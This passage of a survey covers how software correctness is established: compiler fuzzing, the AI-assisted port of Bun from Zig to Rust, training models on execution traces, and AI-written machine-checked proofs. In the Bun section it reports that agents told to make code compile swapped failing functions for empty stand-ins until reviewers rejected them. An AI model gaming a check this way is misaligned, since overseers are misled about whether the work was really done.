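One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, had a mathematical proof that its core translates programs correctly. The mistranslations Csmith found in it were all outside the proved part. Six were in the front end, which first reads and interprets the C code and wasn't covered by the proof at the time. In one case, CompCert 1.6 returned false for the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should be true because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. It had evidently treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns -1 into a very large number. Claude's compiler made similar mistakes 15 years later.

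Two other bugs occurred because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction containing a number too large to encode. The assembler caught these errors, as CompCert's developers had expected.

The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test the next version and found no mistranslations, though they found some in every other compiler they studied. In particular, CompCert had none of the complicated optimizer bugs that they found in the others. *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, a blog post from an earlier stage of the same work, concludes that proof and testing complement each other and estimates that formal verification makes a system at least ten times as much work to build.

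### Moving Bun to another language

C has many compilers to compare, but for most software the only available reference is an earlier version of the same program. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) used the old version of Bun as the reference when moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is Anthropic's toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, which finished the port in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

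The old program provided the answers in two ways. AI reviewers compared translated files with the originals, and Bun's existing test suite ran against the new version. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux it ran about 60,600 tests containing 1.39 million checks. The new version passed the whole suite on every platform before the merge, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. This mattered because the agents had taken shortcuts at an earlier stage. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, until the reviewers were instructed to reject such workarounds.

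Even so, the port had introduced 19 known regressions (new faults in features that used to work) by July 2026. The team fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- In Zig, Bun's `assert` evaluates the expression inside it in every build. In Rust, `debug_assert!` and everything inside it disappear from the version that users receive. One such line also registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading broke in some projects, although it worked in the developers' own debug builds.
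- For some text with an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte and the Rust version crashed.
- An update command displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because the new code processed color markers after inserting the name instead of before.

So a test suite with over a million checks missed differences that comparing the two versions directly could have exposed, but only on the right inputs. The first fault also shows that the tests must run on the same build that users get. After the port, the team began generating random inputs for all of Bun's parsers around the clock. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. Bun (2026) released the Rust version on August 20, and Bun 1.4.1 later fixed another 202 issues, many of which may be unrelated to the port.

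### When the original is a poor model

The port was meant to make Bun more stable, so the new version was supposed to differ from the old one in some respects. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to build a project. After 2,000 builds it occupied 6,745 MB, while the Rust version occupied 609 MB. The cloud company Prisma reports a similar difference for a script that repeats a storage operation. Memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds on the old version but never exceeded about 118 MB in 4,096 rounds on the new one. Tests that compare only outputs would not detect this improvement, or a port that made memory use worse.

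The Rust version of Bun even failed one test because of an improvement. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The old version had run out of a particular kind of memory on this file, so the test required an error. The Rust version used less of that memory and read the file successfully.

A faithful port also copies the original's mistakes. Bun keeps long file names in a list, and the Zig code for that list had an off-by-one error that could make it write one place past the end. The Rust version had the same error. A separate porting mistake then cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered the old error, and Rust's built-in check stopped the program. Comparing the two versions on smaller projects would have revealed neither problem.

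People who rebuild the source code of video games have only the finished game's machine code, and they write source code that could have produced it, often copying the bugs deliberately. In the strictest form of this work, matching decompilation, they compile their reconstruction with the compiler the original developers used and compare the result with the original byte by byte. Identical machine code behaves identically on every input, including its speed and its bugs, so this check is much stronger than any set of sample runs. But it rejects a reconstruction that does the same thing with different instructions, and it doesn't assess whether a person could understand the source code. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI for such projects, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot attributed this to an agent's ability to check its work against the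 original automatically.

New features need a different reference. When Bun added a type checker for TypeScript in October 2026, its developers based it on Microsoft's. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the new checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which check whether a tool follows the language's rules. If no existing program has a feature, somebody has to decide what the right output is.

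## Can models learn what programs do from the rules of a language and records of execution?

Tests and reference implementations help establish whether a program's final output is right. Running a program also answers the simpler question of what happens at each step. Nobody has to supply an expected result for each step, because whatever the interpreter does is the correct answer. A model trained on records of many runs might learn what code does as well as what it usually looks like.

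### Running a program one rule at a time

An operational semantics defines a language by the steps that its programs take. In the small-step style, each rule describes one tiny change to a pair ⟨s, σ⟩, where s is the code that still has to run and σ is the state, meaning the current value of every variable. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, illustrate the style with a toy language. Three of their rules are enough to carry out an assignment:

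| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| look up | if σ(x) = v, then ⟨x, σ⟩ → v |
| simplify | if ⟨e, σ⟩ → e′, then ⟨x = e, σ⟩ → ⟨x = e′, σ⟩ |
| store | ⟨x = v, σ⟩ → ⟨ε, σ[x ↦ v]⟩ |

Here x is a variable, v is a number and e is an expression. The symbol ε means that no code is left, and σ[x ↦ v] is the old state with the value of x changed to v. Suppose the function `largest` reaches the line `best = x` when `x` is 3 and `best` is 0. The look-up rule turns `x` into 3, so the simplify rule turns the line into `best = 3`. The store rule then sets `best` to 3 in the state.

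A language's semantics is executable if software can apply its rules. Once a researcher has written the rules in the notation of the K framework, K can run programs according to them. Researchers have written K definitions of C, Java and Python.

An execution trace usually records whole lines and leaves out the smaller steps within them. This is the trace of the original `largest`, which starts `best` at 0, on the list [3, 1, 2]:

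| Step | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `best = 0` | `best` is 0 |
| 2 | `for x in xs` | `x` is 3 |
| 3 | `if x > best` | true |
| 4 | `best = x` | `best` is 3 |
| 5 | `for x in xs` | `x` is 1 |
| 6 | `if x > best` | false |
| 7 | `for x in xs` | `x` is 2 |
| 8 | `if x > best` | false |
| 9 | `for x in xs` | the list has ended |
| 10 | `return best` | returns 3 |

Every row can become a training example in which the model predicts that row from the code and the earlier rows. Python has a built-in function for recording traces, so only computing time and the amount of code that runs limit the number of examples. The programs don't have to be correct, because a trace of a faulty program still accurately records what the program did. The faulty `largest`, for example, does return 0 on [-5, -2], and its trace shows how.

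### A model trained on 120 million traced functions

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team applied this idea on a large scale in its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025). The team first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion, of which 30% were records of programs running or agents at work. To make the records of programs, the team collected and traced more than 120 million Python functions, using inputs generated both randomly and by another language model. It also traced right and wrong solutions to competition problems, and unit tests from more than 21,000 working copies of software projects. The records of agents came from 3 million attempts to fix bugs, including unsuccessful ones. The team later used reinforcement learning on test results and mathematics.

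In the trace format, each step consists of the local variables just before a line runs, followed by the line itself. Two dots replace any value that hasn't changed. Without the special markers that separate the parts, steps 3 to 5 of the trace above would look like this:

```
{"xs": "..", "best": "..", "x": "3"}     if x > best:
{"xs": "..", "best": "..", "x": ".."}    best = x
{"xs": "..", "best": "3", "x": ".."}     for x in xs:
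```

To find out what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. They tested the models on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions for which a model must predict the output from the input or find an input that produces a given output. They also used SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real GitHub issues.

| Extra training data | Output prediction | Input prediction | Issues solved |
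|---|---|---|---|
| pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 percentage points but did nothing for fixing bugs. Records of agents fixing bugs did help with that.

The full 32-billion-parameter model predicted 87.7% of the CruxEval outputs correctly when it wrote out a trace line by line. When it reasoned in ordinary English, it got 94.3% right but used 1,164 tokens on average instead of 497. It got 66.6% right when it had to answer immediately. About 97% of the individual states it predicted in its traces were exactly right.

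The team also tested whether models could tell if a program would ever stop. No finite trace can show that a program runs forever, so the task requires more than copying the format of the training data. The test had 230 small Python programs, half of which stopped on every input. To get credit for saying that a program might not stop, a model had to name an input that made the program run for more than five seconds. Code World Model scored 94% when it could reason first and 37% when it could not. Always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%.

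Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a score on particular programs. The score is weak evidence for the value of traces, because Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, also scored 94%. *CWM* warns that real software is harder, since the programs are much larger and may contain hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every one that runs forever.

### Where the predicted traces go wrong

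*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the model's mistakes. On functions from HumanEval, the model gave the right output in 91.4% of cases, and nearly half of the failures were traces that exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens. Even a three-line loop produces thousands of lines of trace if it runs a thousand times.

Most of the other mistakes on CruxEval involved text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. To test whether complicated programs caused these mistakes, Rahmani nested simple functions, so that each worked on the result of the last. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model got all 70 examples right at a depth of five. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five. It was right about 95% of the time on the same string functions individually, so if its errors were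 independent, it would have scored about 79% at a depth of five.

The likely cause is the way language models divide text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but it is not among the tokens for `a-.-.b`. A model asked to split the text at the separator therefore has no matching token. An interpreter doesn't have this problem because it works with individual characters.

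Long runs fail for a different reason. Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed after 64 shuffles. The failures usually began when the model wrote down the wrong next line of the program, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model could still track the values, and it got 90% of the final states right after 128 shuffles.

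### Skipping lines and running backwards

Programmers seldom read a full trace. They use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and shows the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger. The model receives the code, a state and a command, such as "go to the end of this function", and predicts the state after the command without writing out the lines in between. The training data combined traces collected for Code World Model with randomly chosen commands.

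A version of Code World Model with this extra training correctly predicted 83.2% of CruxEval outputs in one jump when the command specified the line to stop at, and 77.9% when it specified only the function's return. The original model got 58.1% right when predicting the return value in one step. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the program. Most errors were in the values of variables, while the models usually predicted the next line correctly. A single wrong line can ruin a run of a hundred steps even if such mistakes are rare, so this is consistent with Rahmani's result.

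These models can also work backwards from a result to an input that could have produced it. Different inputs often give the same output, as when lists in different orders are sorted, so Beck and colleagues accepted any input that gave the required output when they ran the function. The larger model succeeded on 66.5% of the CruxEval functions. This could help developers test code. For example, if a developer asked which lists make the faulty `largest` return 0, the model might output [-5, -2], which would expose the bug.

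### Does learning to trace help a model to write code?

The comparison with 8-billion-parameter models suggests that training on execution traces does not make models better at writing code, and an earlier study reached a similar result. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on traces of about 300,000 functions. It predicted 79.7% of CruxEval outputs correctly, compared with 49.3% for a version trained to give the output directly. To handle long runs, another version kept only the current state and discarded earlier steps. It followed one binary counter through 14,055 correct steps in a row. But when they added traces to ordinary training in writing code, the best mixture raised the HumanEval score only from 56.7% to 58.5%, and they found no conclusive improvement.

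In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used English descriptions of program runs instead of raw traces. Another language model described each run step by step, and they kept a description only if its final answer matched the program's real output. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on these descriptions correctly predicted 63.5% of CruxEval outputs, compared with 50.6% after training on full traces of the same programs. Some descriptions reached the right output through mistaken steps, which the check could not detect. The raw traces contained no such mistakes, yet the model learned less from them. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because a list of values doesn't explain why one state leads to the next. Their model also wrote code well for its size, but the descriptions may not be the reason, because it had also trained on many examples of writing code.

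Predicting execution therefore seems to be a fairly separate skill from programming. Rahmani cites other studies in which traces had mixed benefits or made models worse. But most of these experiments used small models, and training a large model to use predicted traces while fixing bugs might produce a different result.

### What happens when the symbols change their meaning?

A model that predicts the result of `2 + 2` correctly may be applying the rule for addition or relying on what it has usually seen follow a plus sign. These are hard to tell apart on normal code, so Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the rules. They wrote a formal semantics for a small version of C with whole numbers, conditions and loops, in both the small-step style and K's coarser style. They then put the complete rules in the prompt and asked 11 models what programs would do. The correct answers came from the K framework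 for the K version and from a purpose-built interpreter for the small-step version.

One variant swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that, for example, `+` meant subtract and `>` meant "less than". With the same swap, `largest` would return 0 on [3, 1, 2], because no element is less than the starting value of 0, and -5 on [-5, -2]. Another variant replaced the usual symbols and keywords with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, so a model could learn their meaning only from the rules.

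Models first took a multiple-choice test on the notation, and most scored nearly full marks. The main task was to give the final value of every variable. This table has results for 162 short programs, adapted by hand from public coding problems, with rules in the small-step style:

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
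| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |

The difference between the last two columns is the best evidence for the claim in the paper's title. In both variants the model has to look up what each symbol means. Most models could follow the rules for unfamiliar symbols, but they went back to the usual meaning of a plus sign even when given a different definition. If unfamiliar rules were the main difficulty, the new symbols should have caused at least as many errors as the exchanged ones.

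The results depended on how the rules were written as well as on habit. With the exchanged meanings, QwQ scored 7% using small-step rules and 71% using K's rules for the same programs.

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had difficulty with longer programs. On 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 73% without any rules in the prompt and 69% with the usual small-step rules. It scored 39% when the rules exchanged the symbols' meanings and 47% when they used new symbols. The model had no habits to override with the new symbols, so much of the difficulty was probably in applying unfamiliar definitions hundreds of times without error.

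Another task asked for the rules that apply, in order, to code that leaves the variables unchanged until its last step. Gemini scored 94% on this under the usual small-step rules and 96% under the exchanged ones. The hardest task was to write out a full trace with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models ever got one completely right, and Gemini, the best of them, succeeded on 32% of the short programs with the usual meanings. It gave the right final state for 99% of those programs, so it evidently doesn't need to be able to list every small step to find the answer.

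All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026. Scores already varied widely with capability. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63% on the exchanged meanings, its later GPT-5-mini scored 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing on short programs. Newer models probably do better still, and the results don't show that language models in general cannot follow a new semantics. Doing so reliably over hundreds of lines is harder, and results on short programs don't show whether models can do it.

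Symbols sometimes have unusual meanings in real code too. Python lets programmers redefine the plus sign for their own types, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which `X(10) + X(3)` produces 7. A model that assumed the usual meaning would misjudge that code, but the assumption is correct and saves effort on nearly all other code.

### Looking for the program's state inside a model

Researchers can also look for signs of execution in a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. They train a probe, which is a small, separate classifier, to read some fact from these numbers. If the probe can read a variable's current value, the model may be keeping track of it.

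Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on 500,000 programs for Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had six to ten commands, such as "move" and "turn left", and no loops or conditions. Each training example contained five pairs of starting and final grids followed by the program, but not the grids in between. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. As it wrote, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe had an average accuracy of 82.3%, and the probes became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs.

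The probe might have learned to run the programs itself, using a record of the commands in the hidden states. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, for example by swapping left and right, and trained new probes to read the robot's state under the changed meanings. If the hidden states held only the commands, these probes should have done as well as the originals, but they did worse. The best probe's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.6% when left and right were swapped, and to 76.1% under a more drastic change. The simplest kind of probe fell from 63.2% to 57.3% and 53.1% under the same two changes. This supports the conclusion that the model itself represented some of the robot's state. But the drops are modest, and a powerful probe can work out a mirrored position from the original one, so the results do not show how much of the 82.3% came from the model.

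Evidence from larger models and real code is mixed. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple probes find representations of programs in models trained as coding agents. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could read the final value of a variable in real Python programs from four code models. The probes did about as well as guessing among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. The models' own answers were right 70% to 75% of the time, so the information was presumably present in a form or place that the probes missed. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that the opposite error is also possible, because a probe may extract information that the rest of the network cannot use.

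The probing results and the experiments with changed rules can be reconciled. The Karel model learned one fixed meaning for each command, and its hidden states matched that meaning better than they matched altered meanings. A model that has learned the usual meaning of a plus sign in this way could track ordinary programs well and still fail when a prompt redefines the sign. On this reading, models learn what programs in familiar languages do, but most of those tested were much worse at applying new rules given in a prompt.

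### Why predict what a computer could simply run?

When code can run safely, it makes sense to run it rather than have a model predict the result. An interpreter runs `largest` on a short list in microseconds and gives the right result every time, while a model needs hundreds of tokens and is sometimes wrong. Errors also accumulate when a model predicts one line at a time. The model that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested this way got 96.3% of the states right but only 73.3% of the outputs, which is roughly what independent errors over eight lines would produce. If a developer scored programs with predicted outputs instead of real ones, the model's mistakes would add to the false accepts and false rejects that the tests already cause.

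Prediction is more useful when code can't run. A function may be half written, or may need a library, a database or a machine that the agent can't reach. Beck and colleagues also mention the time it takes to restart a program after each change, which a model could avoid by starting from a state partway through the run. Prediction is also useful for working out earlier states from later ones, because an ordinary interpreter only runs forwards.

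A model can also combine prediction with execution. In an example from *CWM*, the model wrote a solution to a competition problem, predicted its output on several inputs, and then ran it to check the predictions. A mismatch would have shown that the model had misunderstood either the problem or its own code.

### What traces leave out

Traces are accurate but leave out some things that affect a program. Code World Model's traces omit effects outside the program, such as changes to files, and global variables, which many functions can share. Ding and colleagues excluded every program that used outside resources or random numbers, because their format recorded only changes to variables.

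The visible state of a program doesn't always determine what happens next. A line that fetches an exchange rate from an online service can return a different number each day, and a line that picks a random element from [3, 1, 2] has three correct results. A trace records only one of them, so a model trained to reproduce it would learn to treat that result as the only right one. Similarly, when a program does several things at once, its operations can interleave in many orders, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. If an agent removed a program's locks to make it faster, the program could produce thousands of normal traces before two operations collided.

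Traces also contain no information about what the programmer wanted. The interpreter runs `largest` on [-5, -2] and produces 0 without raising an error. A model could predict every step of that run perfectly, but the trace would give it no evidence that 0 is wrong.

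## Can a machine-checked proof replace testing?

Unlike a trace, a specification states what the programmer wanted, and a proof checker can confirm that a program meets it on every allowed input. Few developers have used such proofs because they took so long to write. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

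Language models can now write most of a machine-checked proof. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published machine-checked results about widely used software, with proofs that ran to millions of lines.

### Proving that `largest` is correct

A function's specification usually consists of a precondition, which must be true when the function is called, and a postcondition, which must then be true of its result. For `largest`, the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result occurs in the list and no element exceeds it. If a caller breaks the precondition by passing an empty list, the function may do anything, including crash.

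Here is the repaired function, which starts from the first element, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  for i := 0 to |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
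  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. The verifier needs them because it can't check the loop separately for every possible list length. With the invariants, it has only three things to check.

1. They hold at the start. `best` is the first element, which exists because of the precondition, so `best` is in the list. The loop hasn't processed any elements yet, so none of them can exceed `best`.
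2. Each pass preserves them. If the next element is larger than `best`, it becomes the new `best`. It is in the list, and it exceeds the old `best`, which was at least as large as everything before it. If the next element is not larger, `best` stays the same and still meets both conditions.
3. They imply the postcondition at the end. By then the loop has processed the whole list, so no element exceeds `best`.

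If the first line of the body were `best := 0`, the first check would fail, because 0 need not be in the list. Choosing other invariants would not help, since the postcondition would then be false for [-5, -2]. A full proof must also show that the loop ends, which is obvious here because the list is finite. For other loops, Dafny may need a "decreases clause", which names a quantity that gets smaller on each pass.

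Dafny turns these checks into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to settle them automatically. The programmer still has to supply the invariants, and a true invariant may be too weak for the proof. For example, `best >= xs[0]` holds throughout the loop but doesn't cover the other elements. If it replaced the second invariant, Dafny would reject the function even though the code is correct. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), most software developers have never learned the logic needed to write these annotations. Its developers therefore built dafny-annotator, in which a language model proposes annotations and a search procedure tries them out.

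### Why an unreliable model can write the proof

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes commands called tactics, for example "consider both cases of this condition" or "simplify". The tactics produce a complete formal proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on a solver's answer being correct.

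One step in the proof for `largest` concludes that the new element *x* is at least as large as an earlier element *y*, because *x* exceeds `best` and `best` is at least as large as *y*. The kernel checks that the rule used in this step needs two facts of exactly this form and that the proof has already established both. If a model used the same step in the case where *x* does not exceed `best`, the first fact would be missing and the kernel would reject the proof. The check is the same whether the model reasoned carefully or guessed.

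This makes repeated attempts much safer than they are with tests. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. A judge that accepts 1% of invalid proofs would accept about ten bad proofs for every good one. A sound kernel accepts only the good one, however poor the model is. In the formula from the discussion of test suites, *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass, becomes zero, so every program that passes meets the stated specification, though the specification itself may be weak or mistaken.

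Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof a model makes up and forces it to try again. The checker's kernel could still have bugs, but it is small enough for several groups to write their own. Lean's developers list versions in C++, Rust and Lean, and run a public site that compares independent kernels. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Dafny's results depend on more software than Lean's, including the solver and the code that translates programs into formulas.

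### From fuzz tests to statements about every input

Anthropic and the company Theorem found an inexpensive source of specifications in tests that already existed. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, fuzzes open-source libraries with the help of short programs called harnesses. Each harness is an entry point: it takes a string of bytes, passes it to a library and lets the fuzzer watch for a crash. A run that doesn't crash shows that the library can handle one input. The corresponding theorem covers all of them:

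for every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, running the program on *b* ends normally

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so the 100 billion fuzzing runs on Bun's parsers would cover practically none of them.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved for 239 entry points that the program exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check). The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

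These theorems are about compiled instructions rather than C source code, so they need a mathematical model of the machine. The model defines what each instruction of RISC-V, an open processor design, does to the registers and memory, much as the small-step rules in the previous section define what an assignment does. It also describes how Linux responds when the program requests input or memory. The proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct, because any mistranslation is already in the instructions they cover. They also don't need a rule for undefined behaviour in C, because the compiled instructions already determine what happens.

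The proof is very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. No person could read all of it, but no one needs to, because the kernel checks it.

OpenNET reports that while attempting the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logical errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof has to cover every case, so it can't be completed if some combination of values leads to a crash, whereas a fuzzer finds the crash only if it happens to generate the bytes that trigger it. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired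 program and doesn't protect users of the old one.

### What a no-crash proof covers

A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than a proof that it is correct. The faulty `largest`, which starts `best` at 0, never crashes on a list of integers and returns 0 for an empty list. The repaired Python version crashes on an empty list because the list has no first element. If we required a proof that the function never crashes on any list of integers, the faulty version would pass and the repaired one would fail. A harness that skipped empty lists and asserted both parts of the postcondition would reverse those results, but someone would have to write the assertions.

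The proofs also hold only under the conditions in the model. EconoTimes lists a single thread (one sequence of operations at a time), a fixed memory budget, and a static binary, which has its libraries built in. OpenNET notes that threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware can still cause problems. Claude did not finish a proof for every target. Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets Claude could not prove, and proofs for targets whose code needed no changes.

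The proofs also cover different machine code from what most users run. They apply to RISC-V programs with a simple C library, musl, built in. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load the standard C library, glibc, separately (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). A bug in the logic of a library's source code would probably appear on both RISC-V and x86, so the proofs are good evidence for x86 users too. They aren't a guarantee, because the compiler's x86 output could contain a different mistake.

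The security firms Zellic and V12 have begun to work on x86 directly. Leip shows why this is harder by comparing versions of one small function, `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version in musl has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version that glibc selected for the firms' processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimized for speed. Even a simple program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own first line.

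Zellic and V12 have proved a security property for complete runs of one such program, including its start-up and its use of memory. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a crash during start-up but limits what the program may do before the crash. It also assumes a particular processor and that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds. This work shows that the method works on x86, but unlike the RISC-V project, it does not cover many libraries.

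The same Anthropic project included two proofs of stronger statements. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the format's published specification. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard Python implementation. Python has no official formal semantics, so the second proof depends on whether Claude's rules describe CPython accurately. The proof could not establish this, so the researchers used differential testing, comparing the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, about 850 programs at that rate, were known edge cases.

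### Proving that encrypted messages stay secure

A messaging program can run for years without crashing and still reveal people's messages. Google DeepMind therefore chose security properties for the first demonstration of AlphaProof Code, its system for proving facts about software. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes Lean proofs of the core cryptographic protections in Signal, an encrypted messenger, down to machine instructions.

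Cryptographers often prove on paper that a protocol is secure, but a programmer can then make a mistake in the code. A proof about the compiled program covers both the design and its translation into instructions. Google DeepMind verified a small compiled harness that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the harness does not include all of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messenger, so the result doesn't apply to every feature of the app.

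EconoTimes reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long, while Google DeepMind's own summary mentions only "over three million". The work took four weeks, according to the German news report *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026). Human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. People had to review only about 1% of the code.

Google DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into separate copies of the program, and the agents produced a machine-checked proof that each copy was insecure. These proofs are much more informative than a failure to prove the copies secure, because a proof attempt can also fail when the program is secure but the model isn't good enough to prove it. They also show that the security statements were strong enough to exclude these two bugs, since weaker statements might have been true of the faulty copies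 too. The test resembles mutation testing, but it used only two faults.

A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's Rust source code. Signal runs it jointly with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Proofs about source code are usually shorter and easier to maintain than proofs about machine code, which need repair even when a developer only changes the compiler's settings. But a proof about the Rust code relies on both Aeneas and the compiler to translate that code correctly.

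### Writing the program and its proof together

Existing code is difficult to verify because its authors didn't write it with a proof in mind. An agent that writes a program from scratch can choose a design that suits the proof assistant. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave an agent the requirements for an interpreter of RISC-V instructions and no further help. Within 30 minutes, it wrote 1,859 lines of verified Rocq covering all 47 instructions of the basic 32-bit set.

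The agent first separated code that only computes results from code that has effects outside the program, such as reading a file. Rocq's own programming language can express the first kind directly, so the agent wrote the specification, program and proof for that part together. A tool then automatically extracted 2,848 lines of ordinary code. The agent wrote the code with outside effects in the target language without a proof, so this method covers less of a program that consists largely of such code.

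An instruction set is close to ideal for machine-checked proof. Its manual specifies precisely what every instruction does, each instruction is small, and most are independent of the others. Models still need more help with unfamiliar proofs. Lean's developers describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used two Claude models to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

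Code with a machine-checked proof can be fast. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to statistics to protect privacy, runs more than twice as fast as a common unverified library on one of its main tasks. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service.

### How well do models do on benchmarks?

Benchmarks for verified programming either give the model a specification and ask for a program with a proof, or give it a program and ask for the missing annotations. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published results for more than 12,000 specifications. Models at the time solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The order makes sense because Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out, but the tasks also differed between the three languages. The best score on an older task, restoring missing annotations to Dafny programs,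 had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Those scores come from models that are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of current ability. AI provers can now solve nearly all the problems in some tests of mathematical proof. Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence, solves 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a difficult university competition.

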